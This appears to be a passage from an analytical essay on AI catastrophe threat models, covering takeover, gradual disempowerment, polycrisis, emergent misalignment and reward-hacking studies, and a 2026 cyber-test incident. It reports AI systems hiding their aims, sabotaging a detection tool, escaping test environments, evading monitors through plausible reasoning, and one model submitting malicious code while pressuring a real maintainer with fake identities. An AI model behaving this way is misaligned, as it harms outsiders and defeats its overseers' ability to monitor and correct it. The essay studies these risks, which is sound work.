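The second part of their argument begins with competition, which they expect to push companies and governments to give AI more access and authority. Eventually society would reach a "state of vulnerability," in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources and ability to cause a loss of control if triggered. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction," a fault not caused by misalignment. Solving alignment would remove only the first trigger, and nobody can guarantee in advance that a complex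 system will never malfunction. They therefore think it highly likely that society would face a threat of this kind at some point.

This is a good argument against treating alignment as a complete solution, but it doesn't make an eventual loss of control inevitable. A constant risk will almost certainly be realized given enough time, but a risk that falls quickly may never be. If the chance were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues themselves recommend trying to prevent the trigger indefinitely through monitoring, emergency plans and limits on what AI systems can do. A pure malfunction would also have to be hard to stop to cause a loss of control, and a system with no goal to protect has no reason to resist correction.

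### Losing control without AI gaining it

In a takeover, people lose control and AI systems acquire it. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without AI systems acquiring it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where success is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do, and a lottery winner isn't in control, because the win was luck. Power over one thing also may not give people what they want, since a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

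On this account, control requires four things: the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way (which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety, a term from cybernetics), and compatible goals across the parts of an organization. AI can damage any of these just by being disruptive. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, judges become less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI is deciding cases.

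The conclusion follows partly from the broad definition. If losing control means becoming unable to achieve one's goals, a drought can cause it, just as an AI system can. Chin and colleagues accept much of this. They say that control comes in degrees, that it depends on whose control is at issue and at what level, and that such losses have long existed. But a term this broad is not very useful for recognizing emergencies. One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, a problem the airline could presumably fix easily.

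Even if one rejects their definition, a narrower version of the argument still shows that takeover is only one form of loss of control. The safety report's definition requires AI systems to operate outside anyone's control, but they need not control anything themselves. For example, AI systems could compete for electricity until the grid fails, leaving people unable to run their cities, without any of the systems having a plan to rule them.

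A hostile system may still be the most dangerous form of control failure. Most of Chin and colleagues' examples from existing AI are local or reversible. Gruetzemacher expects accidental losses of control to be easier to stop, because the harmful process ends once people break the connections that sustain it. He compares this to automatic trading halts during a stock market crash. A hostile system could adapt to each countermeasure, or wait until people relaxed and start again. The comparison with trading halts is less reassuring where people have come to depend on the systems they would need to disconnect.

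Some theorists reject the question because they think nobody controls anything as complicated as a political system. Chin and colleagues reply that people who can observe such a system and reliably steer it toward what they want do control it, even if imperfectly.

Chin and colleagues also suggest that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. This is harder to accept if the AI can't be redirected. Suppose automated farms that nobody can modify provide everyone with exactly the food they want. People achieve their goal every day, and nothing seems wrong. If they later decide to turn half the farmland back into forest, they will discover that they can't. Chin and colleagues' standard for control requires that people be able to change their goals, so by that standard people will have lost control of the farmland long before they notice.

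## Catastrophe from many systems or gradual dependence

Several researchers have described how a whole society could lose control of its future without any one AI system seizing control, much as people could lose control of the automated farms. In their accounts, many AI systems together cause the damage, or people hand over so many decisions that they can't take them back.

Better training would not prevent a catastrophe that would still happen if every system did what its operator asked. "Asked" is ambiguous, though, because in a specification failure, operators can get what they literally asked for but not what they meant.

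### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the best-known alternative to a sudden takeover. It has two parts, a slow scenario about measurement and a more violent one about systems that seek influence. Christiano expects the two problems to interact.

In the slow story, machine learning makes people much better at achieving anything they can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was good. As AI improves, the gap between these two kinds of task widens. Companies eventually pursue profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and police forces eventually reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into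 thinking their money affects the world.

For a while, people notice these problems and choose better measures. Later, the economy becomes too complicated for them to do this alone, so they give the job to AI too and judge the results by another measure. Christiano expects no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

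In the other story, training produces some systems that seek influence. These systems score well because doing so is a way to gain responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how common they would be. Instrumental convergence suggests there could be many, but training changes systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

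At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, such as an automated company that takes the money and disappears. If people deal well with these small failures, they may never get a larger warning. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts a few systems, and their failures push other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained in. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain by competing for control of what remains than by cooperating.

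Christiano thinks this differs from an ordinary disaster mainly in its aftermath, because people would still have powerful systems they couldn't remove. It could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order one day and their automated forces ignored it. This is still an AI takeover, but by many systems without a common plan. A similar cascade among systems that had learned wrong goals but did not seek influence would fit one of the empty cells in DeepMind's table.

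In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't take back work they had handed to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried. The lack of an alternative would be a problem even if all the systems were obedient.

### The production web

Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network a production web. Its companies replace their workers, who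 receive generous payments, and sell people plenty of cheap goods.

The companies then find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Legal challenges under competition law fail because they depend on showing harm to consumers, who are doing very well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down their well-defended facilities. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

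Critch tells the story several times with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers or banks automating themselves instead of losing business, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. Similarly, stopping a single company might achieve little if competition pushed another into its place.

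### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because both have always needed people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labor. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

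AI could remove these needs one by one. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so businesses give less weight to what they want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much like a state funded mainly by oil revenue. Automated police don't refuse orders. AI systems also produce more of the culture and become people's friends and advisers, which influences what people want.

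Some remedies make the dependence worse. If the state distributes the profits of AI to replace lost wages, citizens come to rely on it for income even though it no longer depends on them. If the state regulates culture to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more power over what they think.

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires any AI to plan a takeover. Strikes, votes and protests may have lost most of their effect by the time people object.

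*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, concerns a smaller kind of disempowerment that affects individual users. It distinguishes this from deferring to an AI, which can be harmless. People who accept good advice from a chatbot may lose nothing, so counting how often they do so would not measure the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The study also suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. Some workers would therefore gain influence at first, which could make the overall trend harder to see.

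### Several crises at once

Other accounts begin with harms that would not be existential by themselves. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

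Her example is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, faults in medical and communication systems get worse, and people who no longer trust one another can't organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Any of these problems might be manageable alone, but each damages the institutions that would deal with the others.

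Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, examines that interaction more closely. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more harm together than they would separately. If H stands for the amount of harm, the central claim for two crises A and B is

H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

with the left side much larger than the right. Bales's main reason is that some crises reduce society's ability to handle any crisis. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. A series of cyberattacks can exhaust the people and money needed elsewhere, as Covid did in British hospitals. The rich may be so well protected that they see little reason to act, and disinformation may prevent everyone else from agreeing on what to do.

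Bales assumes at the start that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that there are no AI agents with unlimited ambitions. The polycrisis could later make these assumptions false. A small group of people might gain lasting power, or competition might lead institutions to hand most decisions to AI. Disorder in society might also make it easier for AI systems to take over. A takeover can therefore be the last step in a polycrisis as well as an alternative to one.

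Events move faster in Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, expects developers to align AI well enough to make it extremely useful, but not to know how to align superintelligence. In his scenario, agents sometimes scheme, developers usually catch them, and the benefits seem to justify continuing. At least three companies are within six months of one another. The move to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, which gives people time to influence events but is too fast for institutions to prepare.

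During this period, five dangers become serious at about the same time: war between countries, misuse of AI by a single actor, a company seizing power, a country seizing power, and rogue AI. Everyone acts under pressure and blames someone else for the race. Hobbhahn expects at least one of the dangers to cause an irreversible catastrophe but can't say which. He finds this unsatisfying, because a single decisive cause would make it much easier to choose what to work on.

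### What obedient systems would prevent

| Account | Technical failure | Why people can't reverse the harm | Would it happen if systems did what their operators meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals | Specification failure | AI outmatches human reasoning and resists correction | Mostly not |
| Influence-seeking systems | Unintended goals learned in training | The systems survive the disaster and resist removal | No |
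| Production web | Objectives that don't match human interests, made worse by competition | People depend on companies they can't shut down | Possibly |
| Gradual disempowerment | None required | People lose economic and political leverage | Yes |
| Accumulative risk | Errors and security flaws, alongside misuse | The systems needed for recovery fail together | Yes |
| Polycrisis | None required, though accidents can contribute | Society can't respond, or a few people keep power | Yes |
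| Chaos | Alignment methods that don't work for superintelligence | It depends on which danger comes first | Yes, through war, misuse or a human seizure of power |

The production web is the hardest case to classify. Critch argues that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, because competition would continue. But a company that serves its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as quickly as its rivals, then spend the profits on what its shareholders want, which presumably includes air and water. Competition between such companies would not obviously lead to extinction.

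For the story to work, something else has to go wrong. The companies might have objectives their owners never intended, as in Critch's version, where training has left each company with a large and opaque set of goals. Or each company's owners might benefit from its production while the damage falls on everyone, as with air pollution. Then every system could do just what its operator meant, and the total harm could still be enormous. Governments exist partly to deal with this kind of problem, so the story also needs a reason why they fail.

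### A worked case: ten supermarket chains

Suppose a country has ten supermarket chains that each make a profit of 2% on sales. One lets an AI system do its buying, with instructions to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. This cuts the chain's costs by 5% of sales. The other chains copy it, competition forces prices down, and profits return to about 2%. Any chain that went back to human buyers would now lose about 3% on sales.

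In this invented example, the AI systems also find that storing food is expensive. Each correctly calculates that its own chain could buy from someone else in an emergency, so it keeps less in reserve. The chains stop training human buyers, and farms that can't negotiate with the systems close or change their methods.

| Year | Share of buying done by AI | Days of food in reserve | Days people would need to take over the buying |
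|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 80% | 10 | 60 |
| 9 | 100% | 4 | 400 |

In year 3, the country could switch off every system at once and still have enough food until people took over, but by year 6 it no longer could. The change wasn't visible, because food was cheap, the shelves were full, and every system was meeting its target.

Suppose voters want their small farms back. No system has a wrong goal, breaks down or resists being switched off. But if only one chain switches off its system, it will lose money, and if all the chains do so together, the food will run out. As with the hospitals that compete for masks, people can control each system and still be unable to easily undo the combined result.

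At this stage the country could still reverse its loss of control. The government could order all ten chains to rebuild their reserves, train human buyers and purchase from small farms. Since the order would apply to every chain, none would lose business to another, and obedient systems would carry it out. The reversal would take several years and make food more expensive.

For it to become permanent, the government would have to lose the ability or the will to give that order. Kulveit and colleagues suggest this might happen because the state depends on taxes from automated companies, officials rely on AI to tell them which laws are workable, and the chains use AI to lobby against the change. All of those systems could be doing what their operators want too. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise say that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose influence and never again have a realistic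 way to restore it. The supermarket example shows how the loss of influence could begin, but the claim that people could never recover it depends much more on what happens to governments and is harder to support.

### Would anything stop it?

AI systems with different owners might keep one another in check. If a factory's AI poisoned a river, a newspaper's AI would have good reason to expose it, and a regulator's AI could act on the story. There is also little reason to expect systems with different goals to fail at the same time. This is a fairly good objection to Christiano's cascade, which requires many failures to coincide.

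The objection is weaker if the systems are all built on the same model. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that one unusual situation could then make every agent fail in the same way. The agents would all confidently reach the same wrong conclusion, and a human supervisor might take their agreement for independent confirmation.

Rivalry between AI systems also doesn't necessarily protect people. In a faster version of Critch's story, three automated organizations avoid fighting by dividing the Earth and the space above it among themselves. In the supermarket case, the systems compete constantly, but nobody has told any of them to preserve the country's ability to change course. A government could deploy a system to do that, but would first have to recognize the problem.

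Kulveit and colleagues extend this reply to institutions. People normally expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state, but companies can also influence the state, and both can influence public opinion. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and culture. So one institution's failure could weaken the others instead of prompting them to correct it.

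Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes things worse, and so show societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Many movements and conflicts in history have changed how people used a technology. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

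The criticism seems largely right, though a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight and stronger democratic institutions. But they doubt that limits on AI would last, because companies would have an incentive to evade them and countries that rejected them would grow faster. Critch describes a similar problem in one version of the production web, where countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Adaptation by individual countries might therefore fail in cases where an international agreement would succeed.

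A slow process gives people time to respond, but the supermarkets' dependence was easiest to reverse in year 3, when there was the least evidence of a problem. Institutions that act only after serious harm might respond vigorously and still be too late to reverse the process easily.

Jedlička doesn't conclude that resistance would make the future safe. People may react violently just because they expect advanced AI, as depositors can ruin a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. That possibility makes a smooth decline less likely but Hobbhahn's chaos easier to imagine.

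Finally, some of these outcomes might not be existential, since people have built new civilizations after earlier ones collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world largely recovered from Covid, and even a much worse breakdown would probably leave some people able to grow food and start again. The production web has a clearer route to extinction, because once people lose control, the companies keep operating and destroy what people need to live.

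Under relative disempowerment, people could be healthy and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward ends of its own choosing. Whether that is an existential catastrophe depends partly on how much one values choosing the future and on whether the loss is permanent.

### Whether these are technical risks

If a technical failure must start with a fault in how people specify, train or supervise a system, both of Christiano's stories clearly qualify. The production web also qualifies in the version where companies acquire unintended objectives, as do the software faults in Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario. The cyberattack in her scenario does not qualify, and neither do the wars and human seizures of power in Hobbhahn's account, though their timing depends on technical progress.

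Gradual disempowerment falls outside this definition when every system works properly. But Kulveit and colleagues also call for research on "ecosystem alignment," or ways to keep networks of people and AI systems responsive to human wishes. Critch complains that technical researchers on existential risk rarely study processes like the production web, even though research on how groups of AI agents learn to cooperate and compete is well established. Someone could simulate the ten supermarket systems together, watch the reserves shrink, and test rules that would keep human buyers in practice. That would be technical research, even though the faults being studied would not be in any single system.

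The takeover scenario mainly leaves out Christiano's slow story, the production web and large accidents under the narrow definition. Under the wider one, it also leaves out cases like the supermarkets, where developers could test every system separately and find nothing wrong.

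## Whether the failures share a cause or an outcome

These accounts of catastrophe differ, but a single scenario could still represent them if every failure came from the same defect or led to the same outcome. Experiments since 2025 have shown that one kind of misbehavior can lead to several others, which makes a common cause more plausible. The case for a common outcome comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think they can predict how AI development will end without knowing how it will get there.

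### Misbehavior that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

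Flawed code alone did not produce this effect. The researchers trained another model on the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a computer security class, and that model behaved normally. The original examples probably taught GPT-4o to act like someone who would harm a trusting customer, both when writing code and elsewhere. In another experiment, a model learned to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared. Its other misbehavior also appeared only with the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

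Other groups soon reproduced the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers then found a pattern of internal activity, associated with immoral characters in the model's training text, that helped control the effect. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored it.

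In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the models on bad behavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed those cheats. They did not train it to deceive or sabotage anyone.

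When the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers asked about its goals, and in about half of its responses its private reasoning involved hiding its real aims to look safe. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, and its tools were on average 65% as effective as a normal model's.

Preventing the model from cheating also prevented its other misbehavior. Ordinary safety training on conversations worked less well, because the model then behaved properly in conversation but still misbehaved on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable didn't stop it from cheating, but reduced its other misbehavior by 75% to 90%. Prompts that forbade cheating increased the other misbehavior, presumably because the model then learned to cheat against its instructions.

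The researchers made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. The misaligned model was also easy to catch with existing tests. But the training tasks and rewards were real, so the result is better evidence about AI development than the insecure-code experiment.

### A causal link is not a common cause

A burst pipe can short out a building's wiring and start a fire. Repairing the pipe won't put out the fire, and wiring can also catch fire without a leak.

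In Anthropic's experiment, too, telling the model that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but it did prevent most of the misbehavior that would otherwise have followed. Developers can therefore prevent much of the later misbehavior without stopping the cheating. Goals can also go wrong without any cheating, as in CoinRun, where agents ran past the coin even though they had learned from correct rewards. After Anthropic's model became misaligned, training corrected its behavior in conversations but not in its work as an agent.

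The link still matters for estimating risk. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10% chance of learning to cheat and a 10% chance of becoming deceptive. The chance of both is 1% if the two are independent, but 5% if half of the models that learn to cheat also become deceptive. A developer who studied the two failures separately could badly underestimate the chance of both.

The internal pattern that OpenAI found is perhaps the best candidate for a common cause, because several kinds of bad training activated it. But it doesn't explain why an agent fails when a customer rewords a request, or why it succeeds on one run and fails on the next. It is also unclear whether a dangerous planner would have to resemble an immoral character. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI systems have no dedicated "badness" circuits, since the same persistence that makes a system useful would also make it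 seek power. If so, a system could remain dangerous even after its developers had removed everything that resembled an immoral character.

MIRI traces the danger to a broader cause: developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and can't reliably give them particular goals. But it still separates the problem of choosing the right goal (outer alignment) from the problem of getting any chosen goal into a system (inner alignment). It considers inner alignment more fundamental, because the choice of goal matters only once developers can make a system pursue it.

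Whether a cause this broad is useful depends on the decision. It may be enough for a government deciding whether to allow superintelligence at all, because stopping development would prevent every later failure. But it won't help a hospital decide whether to correct the feedback its purchasing system receives, train the system on pandemics, or give staff a faster way to override it.

### Predicting the end without the path

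In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. An ordinary chess player can confidently predict losing to Stockfish, a leading chess program, without being able to predict its moves.

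MIRI applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every kind of ability. It argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, because a system must keep finding ways around obstacles. MIRI expects that present methods would almost certainly give the system the wrong goal. Instrumental convergence would then bring it into conflict with people, and it would win by one route or another because it would plan better than they do. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon.

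If this is right, an engineered virus, an army of robots and a gradual purchase of the world's industry would all lead to the same result. Ruling out one of them would make people little safer, just as preparing for one opening would barely help an ordinary player beat Stockfish.

But chess is an unusually easy case. Its rules allow only a win, a loss or a draw, and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. The comparison also assumes that the stronger player already exists, while the prediction about AI applies only once a system with a wrong goal is much more capable than everyone who might oppose it. MIRI itself says that a less intelligent system's resistance might be only a nuisance. A blackout or a war caused by weaker AI would lead to MIRI's outcome only if people still went on to build superintelligence.

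Sienicki and Sienicki explicitly reject the direct step from advanced intelligence to extinction. For a sudden catastrophe, they lay out an illustrative sequence:

hazard → real-world effects → large-scale spread → failed intervention → civilization-scale catastrophe → failed preservation or recovery → existential outcome

Each arrow needs its own evidence, though some steps may happen together and permanent disempowerment need not involve a disaster at all.

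Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this demand suits accidents better than opponents. A firebreak works because a fire doesn't look for another way around, but a superintelligence would, so blocking one pathway wouldn't make people safe. This reply seems right as far as failed interventions are concerned. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that anyone who blocks one pathway must still examine the alternatives.

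They express the contest between AI and human control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the ability of AI systems to affect the world at time t, and C_control is people's ability to understand, restrict and interrupt them. A growing gap doesn't by itself mean people have lost control. If C_AI rose from 20 to 30 while C_control rose from 50 to 55, the gap (C_AI − C_control) would grow from −30 to −25, but C_control would still be larger. These numbers are invented, and neither quantity has agreed units. MIRI in effect predicts that superintelligence would make the gap so large that the units wouldn't matter.

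Even a very large gap would not determine which of the three endpoints followed.

| Endpoint | Sienicki and Sienicki's definition | What an argument for it must also explain |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Every living member of *Homo sapiens* has disappeared | Why scattered populations in very different circumstances all fail to survive |
| Irreversible collapse | People permanently lose the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilization | Why survivors can't build a viable future, even one unlike the present |
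| Permanent disempowerment | People permanently lose meaningful influence over civilization and any realistic way to restore it | Why people can't take back decisions or replace the systems that make them |

A system could take control of the world without killing everyone, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to reach extinction. They argue that hardly any goal would be best served by keeping people alive. In their account, people would die as the system's industry used up the Earth, or the system would kill them because they might build a rival. This is plausible for a system whose goal is to get as much of something as possible, but less so for one with limited goals or some weak concern for people.

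Their reasoning therefore supports a prediction of disempowerment better than one of extinction. Disempowerment is also the outcome that other failures could most easily share, since a country that depends on obedient systems to run its supermarkets could end up there too. But the comparison with Stockfish doesn't apply to that country, because it has no opponent. The steps that would free it from its dependence would also do little against a hostile superintelligence.

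### Where misuse and misalignment meet

Richard Ngo combines the risks in a different way, by proposing to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Besides the overlaps in monitoring and in the search for hidden triggers, his *Reframing AGI Threat Models* gives an example involving communication between models. Researchers worry that misaligned AI systems could pass each other hidden messages. Ngo compares this to jailbreaking, in which a person writes a prompt that gets past a model's safety training. In both cases, an input makes a model do something bad, and a defense against one might help with the other.

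Ngo also argues that misalignment is really several threats. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is very different from one that an AI company has released to a million people, or one that a major military uses throughout its forces. Misuse varies in the same way, and his "misaligned coalitions" range from small groups to very large ones. Spreading AI widely is dangerous because of the small coalitions, but concentrating it is dangerous because of the large ones, and he fears that researchers will split into political camps over which danger to take seriously.

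His argument is persuasive for monitoring and emergency response but weaker for prevention, where it matters whether a person or an AI system first decides to do harm. Cutting off a criminal's access doesn't stop a model that chooses harmful methods itself, and training a model to follow instructions better would make it more useful to the criminal. His proposal also covers only attempts to seize power illegitimately. It adds human-led seizures of power to the takeover scenario but leaves out the blackout and the supermarkets, because nobody in those cases is trying to seize power.

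### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Even a single incident can be hard to assign to one category. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most they could do.

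In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organizations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

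**Specification** explains part of this. In some runs, AISI had set up the task incorrectly, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could succeed only by going beyond the test. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training, so its instructions didn't fully express what it wanted. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

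**Robustness** seems to explain more. During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. This could have been an honest mistake, so *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. The researchers recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code, in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

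When asked directly after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was outside the task. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25. A simple mistake about the facts can't explain these attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Less capable Anthropic models gave fewer bad arguments, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning," probably aimed at finishing the task.

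The behavior usually recurred when Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the record, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

Either specification or robustness could explain this failure. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish its task. If training rewarded that reasoning even when it was wrong, the feedback was bad and the failure began with specification. But perhaps every target in training really was simulated, so treating targets as simulated was always correct, just as running to the right always led to the coin in CoinRun. In that case the feedback was good and the failure was one of generalization. AISI doesn't have the training records that could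 settle the question.

The gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions also resembles the result of Anthropic's 2025 experiment, in which safety training worked in conversation but not on longer tasks. The similarity doesn't establish that the two models had the same fault.

**Control** failed at the same time, because AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers this the common failure in several recent incidents, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose, but nobody was properly monitoring any of the tests.

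Poor control made the attack possible but not likely, since most agents had the same opportunity and did not use it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other models took none in 44 runs.

| Category | What went wrong | Why it isn't the whole explanation |
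|---|---|---|
| Specification | AISI gave some agents faulty instructions, and training may have rewarded convenient conclusions | Agents also attacked with complete instructions, and the training explanation is unconfirmed |
| Robustness | Mythos 5 recognized the harm when asked but not in how it acted during a long task | Bad feedback in training could have produced the same gap |
| Control | AISI allowed open internet access without live monitoring | Agents stayed within the task in 112 of 122 runs |

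The faults can also make one another worse. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may fail to flag an action if the reasoning contains a bad excuse for it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A fault in the model would then have caused a failure of control.

Newer models appear to behave better, but the reason is unclear. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The newer models may have better goals, or may be better at noticing when researchers are judging them.

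As in the takeover scenario, an agent deceived people because it would help with its task. However, AISI found no attempt to break out of the secure test environment, and nothing in these accounts suggests a goal beyond retrieving the data. In Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence, the attack stopped before it could spread. The maintainer's defense would also have worked against a human criminal, as one would expect from Ngo's argument.

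AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, so it didn't need to know the cause before making these changes. But Anthropic needs to know the cause, because correcting the feedback won't help if it was already good.

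## How likely one scenario is compared with all the others

Even if AI failures have different causes and outcomes, the takeover scenario could still represent them well if it accounts for most of the risk. Judging this requires both the chance of a takeover and the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. If a takeover had a 5% chance and all other routes together had 2%, takeover would be unlikely but still make up most of the risk. If a takeover had a 20% chance and the other routes had 30%, it would be four times as likely as in the first case but make up less than half of the risk. Most published estimates give only one of the two numbers.

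### Carlsmith's six premises

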